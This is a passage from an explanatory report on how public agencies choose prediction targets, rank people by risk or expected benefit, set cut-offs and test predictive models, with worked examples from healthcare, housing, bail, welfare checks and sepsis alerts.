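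Two obvious checks, testing accuracy and comparing enrolment with population, would have missed the problem. The software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help, so a manager comparing these figures might have concluded that the programme favoured them. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients' share of those who qualified would rise to 46.5% if the programme removed the disparity in illness.

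The bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed the target so that the model also predicted how many chronic illnesses a patient would have in the next year, according to NIHCM. This figure comes from an experiment, so it doesn't show how many health systems now use a better target.

The findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged. The size of the gap may well differ elsewhere, but the mechanism should appear wherever equally ill people receive unequal care and a model predicts spending. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or number of visits, even though both partly reflect income and insurance.

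Later work has tried to identify bad targets earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that compares possible targets on a small sample before anyone builds the full model. The researchers tested it on the cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and report that the sample was large enough to identify the least biased of the three.

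Ordinary tests of validity work only if the agency has first written down which concept it wants to measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that these tests would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true if the test compares cost with use, but comparing cost with illness is also a test of validity, and cost failed it.

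The improved target, a count of recorded illnesses, probably has a milder form of the same flaw, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. It also doesn't measure who would benefit most from extra care, which is the purpose of the scores according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

### Two definitions of housing need

Most people would agree that, in healthcare, predicting illness was closer to the aim than predicting cost. In housing, people can disagree about the aim itself, as AI100's two definitions of need show.

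Suppose a city has one vacant flat and two applicants. One is a man who goes to the emergency room every month and has been in jail twice this year. The other is a mother who left a shelter last spring to stay with relatives, who now want her to leave. A model that predicts the cost of future public assistance would probably rank the man first, while a model that predicts a return to the shelter might rank the mother first. The city has a reason to predict cost if it mainly wants to free up hospital beds and jail cells, and a reason to predict returns to the shelter if it mainly wants people to stay housed.

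Both records also have gaps. Public cost counts only the services that people receive, so a homeless person who avoids hospitals appears to cost little, as the Black patients did. Shelter records count only people who come back to the same system, so someone who sleeps in a car or moves to the next county is counted as a success. Asking people directly, with a housing questionnaire such as the VI-SPDAT, avoids these gaps but depends on what they are willing to tell a stranger.

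### Arrest in place of offending

Courts and police forces want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show whom the police arrested. Suppose 1,000 people return from prison to each of two districts, and 200 in each district commit another offence. The police arrest 100 of the 200 in the heavily patrolled district and 50 in the other.

| | Heavily patrolled district | Lightly patrolled district |
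|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| People the police arrest | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

A model trained on the arrests will give people in the heavily patrolled district twice the risk score of people in the other, although both groups are equally likely to reoffend. If the developers then test the model on next year's arrests, the scores will look correct, because the same patrols produced those records. Passi and Barocas stress that performance figures can't reveal an error that affects both the training data and the test data. They describe arrests as a racially biased record of crime, so the error falls more heavily on some groups than on others.

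The agency needs evidence from a different source, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, because more data of the kind it already has would not help. It could also restrict the target to offences that victims usually report, so that the records depend less on where police patrol.

For bail, missed court dates are better recorded, since the court notes who turned up. But the record may not show whether a defendant fled or was on a late bus, and a judge may want to treat those two cases very differently.

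### One aim, two rankings

Perfect records would still leave the agency with a choice to make. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, show this for an agency that wants to protect families from financial ruin. A shock is a sudden loss of money, such as a medical bill or a delayed paycheck. The family's reserve after t months is:

R(t) = u + ct − (total of all shocks so far)

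Here u is the family's initial savings and c is the income left each month after regular expenses. The family is ruined if R ever falls below zero. Shocks arrive at random, β times a month on average, with an average size of μ. For a family with no savings whose income exceeds its average losses:

probability of ruin = βμ / c

The agency has a fixed budget for subsidies and could interpret its aim in two ways. It could protect the family at greatest risk by minimizing the highest probability of ruin, or it could prevent as much ruin as possible by minimizing the sum of all families' probabilities.

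With one subsidy to give, the agency might have to choose between cutting family A's risk of ruin from 90% to 85% and cutting family B's from 50% to 10%.

| | A's risk | B's risk | Highest risk | Expected number of ruined families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 90% | 50% | 90% | 1.40 |
| Subsidy to A | 85% | 50% | 85% | 1.35 |
| Subsidy to B | 90% | 10% | 90% | 1.00 |

An agency that aims to help vulnerable families could choose either A or B. If it wants to protect the family at greatest risk, it should choose A, which lowers that family's risk from 90% to 85%. If it wants to prevent the most ruin, it should choose B, which avoids 0.40 expected ruins, compared with 0.05 for A.

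The formula shows how such a case can arise. Suppose the subsidy is $60 a month. Family A has $1,020 left each month after expenses but loses an average of $918 a month to shocks, perhaps because of a chronic illness. Its risk is 918/1,020, or 90%, and the subsidy lowers it to 918/1,080, or 85%. Family B has only $15 left each month and loses an average of $7.50, the equivalent of one $90 bill a year. The subsidy lowers its risk much more, from 7.5/15, or 50%, to 7.5/75, or 10%, because $60 is four times what the family had left.

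To protect the family at greatest risk, the agency should start with the family that has the highest βμ/c. To prevent the most ruin, it should start with the family that has the highest βμ/c², which is the rate at which the first extra dollar reduces a family's risk. Dividing by c a second time moves families with very little spare income up the list. This ranking assumes that ruin is equally bad for every family; if it isn't, the agency multiplies each family's βμ/c² by a weight.

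Abebe and colleagues prove that these two rankings can be exact reverses of each other, and that each can also be the reverse of a ranking by income, which many assistance programmes use. They don't show that such reversals are common. For example, if the rankings by income and by risk agree and ruin counts equally for every family, the ranking that prevents the most ruin agrees with them too. The model is also simpler than real life, because in it the agency knows each family's income and reserves, income is steady between shocks, and families don't change their spending when they get help.

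Evidence from real households is more modest. *Shooting a Moving Target* (2024) uses Colombian data from before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis to compare ways of choosing who gets social benefits. The usual method there is a means test, which estimates a household's poverty from its recorded characteristics and doesn't track changes in its circumstances. Updating the test's data didn't improve social welfare, but loosening the eligibility threshold did, even though more households outside the target group then received benefits. An agency worried about volatile incomes may therefore gain little from updating the data in an old measure.

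### Checking a target before building the model

An agency can test a possible target with records it already holds and a few weeks of staff time. It should start by tracing some entries back to the people who made them and asking why they recorded them. A billing clerk records a cost to get paid, and a police officer records an arrest after deciding whom to stop. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees reasoned this way about the length of a hospital stay. A patient may spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff, so length of stay is a weaker measure of illness than it seems.

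Frontline staff can then look for cases that the definition gets wrong. A data scientist working on animal health went through clinical notes with a vet to decide which records should count as a given disease. They revised the definition 20 to 30 times, and the data scientist was satisfied once no more than about 10% of cases were wrong. That error rate may be good enough for research on pets, but a benefits agency that labels past claims as fraudulent should accept far fewer errors.

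When a better measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, the agency can collect it for a sample and compare the two measures. Another interviewee used pupils' work in an early software lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and checked it against proper test scores from the few schools that had them. A housing agency could ask 200 past applicants where they have slept since applying, and count how many of those who had not returned to a shelter were homeless. It should make this comparison separately for each group, among people with the same risk score, because that method revealed the gap in illness.

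To find out how much the choice of target matters, the team can train a quick model for each plausible target and compare the lists of people the models select. Suppose two models each fill 500 places from 10,000 applicants. If 450 people appear on both lists, the choice of target decides only 50 places, and the agency can reasonably use the target that is easier to explain. If only 200 appear on both, the choice decides 300 places. Staff should then read the files of people who are on only one list, because the choice of target determines whether they get a place.

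The hardest flaw to see is a group missing from the training data. One interviewee built a model to find patients at risk of celiac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked sick, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The data included nobody who looked well, so the team couldn't tell whether the model worked for such people. They found no feasible workaround and dropped the project. An agency can check for the same problem by listing everyone the model would score and asking who could never have appeared in the training records. For a child-protection model, these might be families no one has ever reported.

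### Who takes part in the choice

These checks call for different kinds of knowledge. Data scientists know which records exist, caseworkers know how colleagues fill them in, and applicants know what happened to them that no record shows. The choice between family A and family B is a matter of values, so the officials publicly accountable for the programme should make that choice openly. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) argues that computing can change how people understand a social problem because it requires an explicit definition. AI100 sees this as an opportunity for public participation, since making a vague goal precise exposes the values that compete within it.

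AI100 cites the example of WeBuildAI, a framework that Lee, Kusbit and colleagues published in 2019 and tried with a food donation service. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they thought the service should distribute food, and the system combined their models by a vote. This gave people influence over the rule, which is more than most consultations offer. But food donation is an easier setting for this than bail or child protection, where some of the people affected are in jail or under investigation. AI100 calls such collaboration promising but warns that it must not be tokenistic.

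Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call token participation "participation-washing". They divide participation into work, consultation and justice, which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) illustrates. People whose data train a model without their consent or payment are doing work. A single focus group about users' preferences is consultation. Participation as justice means a lasting, mutually beneficial relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a model. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participants' work as work and to fit any consultation to its context. They also propose a database of failed participation projects so that others can learn from them.

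Their suspicion has some historical basis. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how American corporations adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s when developing office technology. Involving users improved the products and was meant to save time and money, but it did not have to benefit the users. A caseworker who helps improve a screening tool today could likewise end up with a larger caseload. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies the brokers who bring data scientists and participants together, and treats the gap in power and information between the two groups as the central difficulty. For example, a tenant can hardly object to a target variable if nobody has explained what the database contains.

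Timing is a good test of whether participation is token. If an agency invites people after the developers have settled on a target, they can comment on the screen design but not on who gets housed. Before choosing a target, the agency could instead show them two anonymised lists, one for each definition of need, and ask which people they would be willing to turn away. Participants may disagree, and those in family A's position may want a different rule from those in family B's. The agency then has to choose, and should publish the target it rejected and its reasons.

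## Deciding whom to act on: risk, expected benefit and cut-offs

An employment office that predicts long-term unemployment can give every jobseeker a risk score, but it still has to decide who gets a place on its job-search course. The course is useful only if it changes the outcome, and a risk score doesn't measure whether it will. Even so, agencies often offer places to the jobseekers with the highest scores first, which seems natural.

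### Two possible outcomes for each person

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Each jobseeker has two, Y(0) without the course and Y(1) with it. Each outcome equals 1 if the person would still be out of work after a year and 0 if not. The treatment effect is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both for the same person, who either takes the course or doesn't.

What an office can estimate is the average effect among people with similar records, X. Two quantities matter:

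risk without help: r(X) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

expected benefit: b(X) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X)

The risk rule gives places to the people with the highest r(X), and the benefit rule to those with the highest b(X).

The best way to estimate b(X) is a randomised trial. If a coin toss decides who takes the course, the people who take it and the people who don't are alike on average, so the gap between their unemployment rates measures the effect. Liu and colleagues set out several assumptions an office needs if it relies on its past decisions instead. Among people with the same records, those who got help must not differ from those who didn't in any unrecorded way that affects their chances of finding work, so the estimate fails if caseworkers picked the people who seemed keenest. Every kind of person must have had some chance of getting help and some chance of not getting it. And one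 person's place on the course must not change another's outcome, as it would if graduates took jobs that other jobseekers would have got.

Many risk models estimate neither r(X) nor b(X). Developers train them on records of both people the agency helped and people it didn't, so the scores go out of date when the help changes. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, call bail scores "zombie predictions" when they overestimate risk because they don't reflect recent reforms.

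### One hundred places for three hundred jobseekers

Suppose the office has 100 places and three groups of 100 jobseekers. The figures are invented.

| Group | Long-term unemployed without the course | Long-term unemployed with the course | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The risk rule gives every place to group A and prevents 4 cases, while the benefit rule gives them all to group B and prevents 15. A lottery among all 300 would prevent 7 on average, so in this example the office would do better to choose people at random than by risk score.

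Group A might gain little because its members lack childcare or a recognised qualification, and advice on job applications provides neither. Most of group C would find work anyway. A more accurate risk model would not help, since the office already knows each group's risk exactly.

The two rules could agree if the course were different. A course that halved unemployment in every group would prevent 40 cases in A, 25 in B and 10 in C, so both rules would choose A. The rules also agree when the help works for nearly everyone. Liu and colleagues give the example of Los Angeles County, where researchers predicted who would become homeless in order to offer them cash. If a sizeable payment almost always prevents homelessness, predicting who is at risk is enough to decide whom to pay.

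### Where the people at highest risk gained least

Under the US unemployment insurance scheme Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, states predict which claimants will use up their benefits or stay on them for a long time, and require those at highest risk to attend employment services or training. Black and co-authors studied Kentucky's version in 2003. Liu and colleagues report that its model, which scored claimants from 1 to 20, predicted better than earlier models in other states, but that a claimant's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Better prediction therefore did little to direct the services to the people who would gain from them.

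More detailed evidence comes from a trial of reminders about student aid. American students must renew their application for federal aid every year. In 2017, the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 took 25,167 community college students who had not yet renewed, and randomly chose half to receive extra texts and emails. About 43% of the students who got these reminders filed by the June deadline, compared with 37% of those who did not. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses the results to estimate what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half of the students.

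| Who gets the reminders | Share of all students filing on time |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to file without them | about 38.5% |
| A random half | about 40% |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 41.2% |

As in the invented example, the risk rule did worse than a lottery. A text message seems to help students who are close to filing and to do little for those who are far from it. Students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out responded less, and dropout status alone separated strong from weak responders about as well as the researchers' full model did.

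Athey and colleagues got their best result by favouring students with a middling chance of filing without a reminder. This secured about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, while targeting the students with the largest estimated effects secured 68%, although the margins of error overlap. They predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and estimated that factor from the trial. If the factor were 1.5, a reminder would raise a 50% chance of filing to 60%, but a 5% chance only to about 7% and a 95% chance only to about 97%.

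Choosing the students most likely to file would also have worked well. But before the trial, someone could have argued just as plausibly for choosing those least likely to file.

The same conflict can arise in anti-poverty programmes, where a family's living standards matter more than a delayed form. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied cash transfers in rural Kenya using data on 4,749 eligible households. They used each household's characteristics to predict how poor it would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the poorest half with the half that gained most, two groups that can overlap. Without the transfer, consumption per person would have been 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half that gained most. But the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that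 gained most. Larger households and those headed by middle-aged adults gained more, while households headed by the young and the old were more likely to be poor.

The answer depended partly on the outcome measured. Some evidence suggested that poorer households gained more on an index of food security. The researchers suspect this is because every household got the same sum, which buys less food per person in a large family. The pattern reversed when they looked at total food consumption. They also cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no evidence of a conflict between need and benefit.

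Cook County, Illinois, for a time used risk scores to recommend which defendants should await trial under supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring. An analysis of county data by Liu and colleagues suggests that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants. Within each racial group, then, selecting the riskiest defendants would tend to pick those whose attendance improved most. But the effects were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants at similar risk, so a single risk cut-off would put some people on monitors for relatively little improvement.

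Liu and colleagues caution that these estimates are not enough to recommend a policy. They come from past decisions, and judges may have acted on things that no record shows, such as a defendant's manner in court. The court also gets the benefit of better attendance while the defendant bears the monitoring, so a court can hardly use the benefit rule to allocate monitors as if they were places on a course.

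### Reasons to start with the highest risk anyway

The agency may have duties besides preventing the most cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge strong moral reasons for giving priority to people who would be worst off without help. They quote guidance on pretrial services that recommends giving limited resources to those "assessed as the least likely to succeed". An agency can test how far it accepts this argument by quantifying the trade-off. In the jobseeker example, choosing group A makes sense only if preventing one case there is worth more than preventing 3.75 cases in group B (15 divided by 4).

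Haushofer and colleagues did something similar for the Kenyan transfers, asking which households a government would choose if it valued an extra dollar more when the recipient was poorer. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the government's preferences are "extremely redistributive". This applies to one programme in one region, and it doesn't mean the poorest should get nothing. In the 2022 version, they suggest that a government could give cash to the households that gain most from it and run a separate programme to remove whatever holds the poorest back. Similarly, the office could look for something that helps group A more than the course does.

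The risk rule is also easier for the public to accept. People readily understand why the sickest patient or the family nearest eviction comes first. It is harder to tell someone in group A that the office refused them a place because the course wouldn't help them much, especially if the reason is a disadvantage they didn't choose. Staff may also resist choosing by expected benefit. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers could see which employment programme would help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored the suggestions.

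In practice, effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Suppose 40% of a group of 1,000 jobseekers become long-term unemployed. An office that observes all 1,000 can estimate the underlying rate to within about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If it gives half of them the course at random, it can estimate the effect only to within about 6 points. If it compares the effects in two such groups, the margin of error is almost 9 points. In the student trial, where effects differed between groups by about 5 points, Athey and colleagues needed thousands of students to detect the difference. Even then, the differences their model predicted between students were too large. The slopes they measured ran from 0.55 to 0.79, where a slope of 1 would have meant that the predicted differences were right.

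The choice of method can also lead to worse targeting. Haushofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary regression, a standard tool for deciding who gets benefits. The households selected this way gained substantially less from the money, mainly because the regression wrongly predicted large gains for them.

For these reasons, the risk rule is a defensible starting point for an agency that has no trial data, but it relies on a guess about who benefits. When there are more eligible people than places, the agency can check that guess by filling some of the places at random and comparing the people who got one with those who didn't.

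### Setting the cut-off

The agency has to decide how far down the list to go, whichever quantity it ranks people by. It can base the cut-off on its capacity or on the consequences of errors.

A capacity cut-off requires no judgment about costs. If staff can check 300 claims a week, they check the 300 with the highest scores, and the cut-off is the lowest score among them. But the cut-off moves with the workload, so staff may check a claim with a score of 0.30 in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The method also doesn't show whether the last check was worth making or whether the next one would have been.

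The other method starts from how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that the outcome will occur. Let C_FP be how much worse a false positive is than the right decision, and C_FN how much worse a false negative is.

- If the agency acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If it doesn't act, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

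It should act when acting has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose an unnecessary check does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 4. The cut-off for checking a claim is then a 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, chance that it is wrong. For a claim with a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected harm is 0.7 if staff check it and 1.2 if they don't, so they should check it. For a claim with a 10% chance, the figures are 0.9 and 0.4, so they should leave it alone. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a court considered wrongly detaining someone nine times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, its cut-off would be 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, and few defendants are likely to have a risk that high.

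The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the agency can use past cases to add up the cost of the errors at each possible cut-off, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. For example, the lower cut-off for the 10,000 food-assistance claims in the opening section produced 490 false positives and 40 false negatives. With a cost of 1 for each false positive and 4 for each false negative, the total is 490 + 160 = 650. The higher cut-off produced 196 false positives and 80 false negatives, for a total of 196 + 320 = 516, so it is the better choice. If a false negative cost 10 instead of 4, the totals would be 890 for the lower cut-off and 996 for the higher one, and the lower cut-off would be better.

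The two methods work best together. If the cost cut-off is 20% but staff run out of time at 35%, the agency should work from the top and stop at 35%. The agency then considers the claims between 20% and 35% worth checking but can't check them, and their number is a good argument for a larger budget. If staff still have time when they reach 20%, they should stop there and do something else.

The formula also assumes that acting on a true case puts it right. A check can correct a wrong claim, but a course prevents unemployment only some of the time. Suppose a place on the course costs 1 unit and a case of long-term unemployment costs 5. Giving a place to someone who would have found work anyway wastes 1. Denying a place to someone whose long-term unemployment it would have prevented loses 5 but saves 1, a net loss of 4. These are the same error costs as before, so if the course always worked,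 the office should offer it to anyone with a risk above 20%.

If the course works only sometimes, a place is worth its cost when 5 × b(X) is greater than 1. The cut-off is still 20%, but it now applies to the expected benefit instead of the risk. Group B has the largest expected benefit, at 15 percentage points, which is below the cut-off, so none of the three groups qualifies and the office should close the course. If the office applied the 20% cut-off to the risk score, it would send everyone in groups A and B to the course.

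### The matrix behind a bail recommendation

Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial tool, need a further step between score and recommendation. The tool estimates two risks for a defendant who is released, missing a court date and committing a new crime. A decision matrix then combines them. One risk determines the row, the other determines the column, and the cell where they meet contains the recommendation. A simplified version, with invented entries, might look like this:

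| | Low risk of new crime | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of missing court** | Release | Release | Supervise |
| **Medium risk** | Release | Supervise | Supervise |
| **High risk** | Supervise | Supervise | Consider detention |

A defendant with a medium risk of missing court and a low risk of a new crime would get a recommendation for release. If the risk of a new crime were also medium, the recommendation would be supervision. The judge can depart from the recommendation in either case.

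The scores are estimates that can be tested against later records, but the entries in the cells are policy choices that reflect how much freedom the court is willing to take from people who would have returned to court without trouble. It is hard to find out who made these choices for the Public Safety Assessment. The tool's official website and local courts' documents include a matrix, but Liu and colleagues report that it is unclear how its thresholds were chosen.

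The formula for the cut-off can at least reveal what a threshold implies. Rearranging it gives:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − cut-off) / cut-off

If a matrix recommends supervision once 30% of similar defendants would miss court, that threshold implies that a missed court date is about 2.3 times as bad as supervising someone unnecessarily (0.7 / 0.3). A county can ask its judges and residents whether they agree with that ratio. It should ask again if it borrowed the matrix from elsewhere, because base rates can be far lower locally than in the tool's training data. If a cell that meant a 30% risk in the training data means 3% locally, keeping the same recommendation raises the ratio to about 32 (0.97 / 0.03) without anyone in the county having chosen it.

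Anyone combining two outcomes must also decide how much each should count. For their analysis of Cook County, Liu and colleagues represented the county's matrix as a single cut-off on the sum of the two risks. Taken literally, that sum counts a missed court date as heavily as a new crime, whereas a matrix can treat them differently.

Liu and colleagues also quote guidance that release conditions should be the "least restrictive" that reasonably assure court appearance and public safety. This points towards the benefit rule, because a condition that doesn't change a defendant's behaviour can't be necessary. The guidance about giving resources to those least likely to succeed points towards the risk rule. A matrix based on risk alone follows the guidance on resources and leaves the judge to apply the "least restrictive" principle. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, examined the separate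 question of whether judges who see the assessment get better results.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

When places are very scarce, the way an agency divides them between categories of people can matter as much as the scores. Moon and Guha compare two methods. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. If places run out partway through a category, Moon and Guha assume that everyone in that category has an equal chance of getting a place. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the places, so every category gets some. Serving people in order of risk score is strict ranking with one person in each category.

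Suppose 200 people apply to a city for housing, and the city gives priority to the 100 who are over 60. Half of the applicants live in North district and half in South. North has 80 of the older applicants and 20 of the younger, and South has 20 of the older and 80 of the younger. The table shows an applicant's chance of getting housing in each district when the city has 150 places and when it has 50. Under weighted shares, older applicants get 60% of the places.

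| | North | South | Difference | North's chance relative to South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 150 places | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.5 times |
| Strict ranking, 50 places | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 4 times |
| Weighted shares, 150 places | 84% | 66% | 18 points | 1.27 times |
| Weighted shares, 50 places | 28% | 22% | 6 points | 1.27 times |

In the first row, 150 places house all 100 older applicants and half of the younger ones, so North gets 80 + 10 places and South gets 20 + 40. With only 50 places, the city houses half of the older applicants and nobody else, so North gets 40 and South gets 10. Both districts lose 50 places, so an official who looks at the difference in percentage points would conclude that the cut had left the gap unchanged. But South had fewer places to begin with, so a South resident's chance fell from two-thirds of a North resident's to a quarter of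 it.

Under weighted shares, the cut reduces every category's places by the same proportion, so the ratio between the districts stays the same unless a category gets more places than it has people. With a 70% share, for instance, the 100 older applicants would get 105 of the 150 places, and the city would need a rule for the five left over.

Moon and Guha show the same pattern with shelter data collected in a large North American city in October 2024. They suppose that the city gives families priority over single adults for permanent housing and can house 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people. Under strict ranking, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other residents would get housing. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee's chance 26% higher. The researchers also try arbitrary weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, which reduce the relative gap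 to 13%. The gap arises because the two groups contain different proportions of families, although neither rule refers to refugees.

They conclude that, under strict ranking, relative gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce, but scarcity alone doesn't cause this. In the housing example, once the city has 100 places or fewer, only older applicants get one, and the ratio stays at 4 however far the number of places falls. It would be much larger only if South had hardly any older applicants. If South had one and North had 99, the ratio would be 99. An agency that expects cuts should therefore check who is in its top category, because the makeup of that category determines the gap when resources are scarce.

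Strict ranking also makes the chances of lower-ranked people depend on changes they can't predict. If 50 more older people applied when the city had 150 places, the younger applicants' chance would fall from 50% to zero. With fixed shares, the extra applicants would reduce only the chances of other older applicants.

Moon and Guha argue that people in need may judge a system by such relative chances more than by percentage points. This is plausible, but they didn't ask shelter residents. Their model also covers only one round of allocation, whereas real applicants may wait through several.

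The city wanted to put older applicants first. With 50 places, strict ranking houses 50 of them and weighted shares house only 30. If age is a good guide to who would suffer most on the street, narrowing the gap between the districts leaves 20 of the most vulnerable applicants without a place. If the city chose the age of 60 mainly because the database recorded age, those 20 have a much weaker claim to the places.

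## Testing a model before it affects anyone

Developers can make a model look accurate by testing it on records that closely resemble its training data. The agency needs to know how the model will perform on future cases in its own offices. It can find out in stages by tracing where the data came from, testing the model on a later period than it was trained on, validating it on local cases, comparing it with a simple rule, measuring errors by group, and running it alongside current practice without acting on its predictions. Most of these tests need only old records, so the agency can identify a bad model at little expense.

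### Tracing the data

The agency should trace the model's inputs as it traced the target, by finding out who fills in each field, when and why. The most common problem is that a field is filled in after the point when the model has to make its prediction. For example, a benefits database may record the date of the last home visit, and inspectors may mostly visit people they already suspect. A model trained on this field will predict errors very well in the test but much worse in use, because a new claim has no home visit yet. Warning signs include surprisingly high accuracy and fields that staff often update after they learn the outcome.

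The agency also has to find out which cases have a known outcome. A benefits office knows the outcome only for claims it checked, a court only for defendants it released, and an employment office knows how jobseekers fare with its help only for those it helped. This is called the selective labels problem because past decisions selected which outcomes ("labels") are on record.

### What selective labels do to accuracy figures

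Suppose an office received 10,000 claims last year. Staff checked the 500 that looked most suspicious and found that 150 were wrong. Among the 9,500 unchecked claims, another 150 were wrong, but nobody noticed. A new model flags 400 of the 10,000 claims. Staff had already checked 200 of these and found 120 wrong. The other 200 were never checked, and 45 of them are wrong, but the office doesn't know that.

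| How the office counts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| It uses only the checked claims | 60% | 80% |
| It treats every unchecked claim as correct | 30% | 80% |
| It somehow knows the truth about all claims | 41% | 55% |

Both methods available to the office overstate recall, because the model is better at finding the kind of error that staff already look for. One method overstates precision and the other understates it.

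In bail decisions, the same problem can hide dangerous errors. Suppose 100 defendants have each missed court three times before. The judge releases only the 20 who have a relative in the courtroom promising to bring them back, and 2 of those 20 miss court. The court's records don't include the relatives' promises, so a model trained on them learns that people with three missed dates have a 10% risk of missing court again. If the court relied on that score and released all 100, far more than 10 might miss court. A test on released defendants would not reveal the error, because it would include only those 20 people.

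The most direct remedy is to check some cases at random. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council, describes a plan to do this for welfare. The city wanted to add random checks to those that follow a suspicious signal, to see whether bias affects whom staff investigate. When errors are rare, however, a precise estimate takes many random checks. In the example above, 500 random checks among the unchecked claims would find about 8 errors, but could easily find 3 or 13 by chance. The office's estimate of all the errors it had missed could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to 250.

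A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to test a model, but an analyst can use differences between judges. If the court assigns cases by chance, a lenient judge will release many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes help fill the gaps in the strict judge's records. This method provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge detains. For them, the analyst can only try different assumptions, for example that they would miss court twice as often as similar people who were released, and check whether the model still looks better than the judges.

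Retraining on new records doesn't solve the problem if the model's predictions now determine which cases get an outcome. As Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn, biased training data can then lead to decisions that produce more biased data.

### Holding out a later period

Developers often set aside a random part of their records for testing. These cases come from the same months as the training data, when the same rules and economic conditions applied, so they can't show what happens when conditions change. It is better to train on earlier years and test on a later one, as in the study of the German jobseekers. The gap between the training and test data should match how long the model will be used before it is retrained. If an agency plans to retrain its model every two years, it should test the model on cases from two years after the training data end.

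Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give several reasons a model might fail this test. A new policy can change how staff collect and label data, a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can make old patterns useless, and people who want to evade a fraud check can learn what triggers it.

Testing can reveal two kinds of failure. The model may rank claims less accurately, so that the same number of checks finds 45% of the errors instead of 60%. Or it may rank them as well as before while its scores drift, so that only 12% of the claims scored 0.20 prove wrong instead of 20%. Developers can often correct drifting scores with recent data, but a worse ranking usually requires a new model. A model that passes can still become less accurate later, so the agency has to keep monitoring it after adoption.

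### Local cases and the Epic sepsis model

Many agencies buy a model that someone else trained on data about other people. Liu and colleagues warn that performance can vary widely even between places that seem similar, so buyers often can't rely on the vendor's performance figures. An external validation tests the finished model on cases from a place not involved in its development.

The standard cautionary example is a model from the software company Epic, which many American hospitals used to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In an external validation published by Wong and co-authors in 2021 and summarised by Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

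Alerting on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 33% with the same number of alerts, which is less than twice as many. If 70 out of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model produces 180 alerts, about 23 correct and 157 false, and misses 47 patients. Staff who get about seven false alerts for every correct one may stop paying attention to them.

Later studies of other sepsis systems were more encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which one system also worked at a second location, and a 2024 study that found lower mortality after a hospital introduced another system. The 2024 study compared mortality before and after the change, so other improvements in care may explain part of the drop. These studies suggest that sepsis prediction can work, but a hospital still has to test the particular product it wants to buy.

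A local test needs enough true cases. With 100 of them, the margin of error for recall is about 10 percentage points. If 2% of claims are wrong, the office needs about 5,000 claims with reliable outcomes to get those 100. A small agency may not have that many. It could pool its cases with those of similar agencies nearby, though the pooled result may hide differences between them.

### The simple rule as a rival

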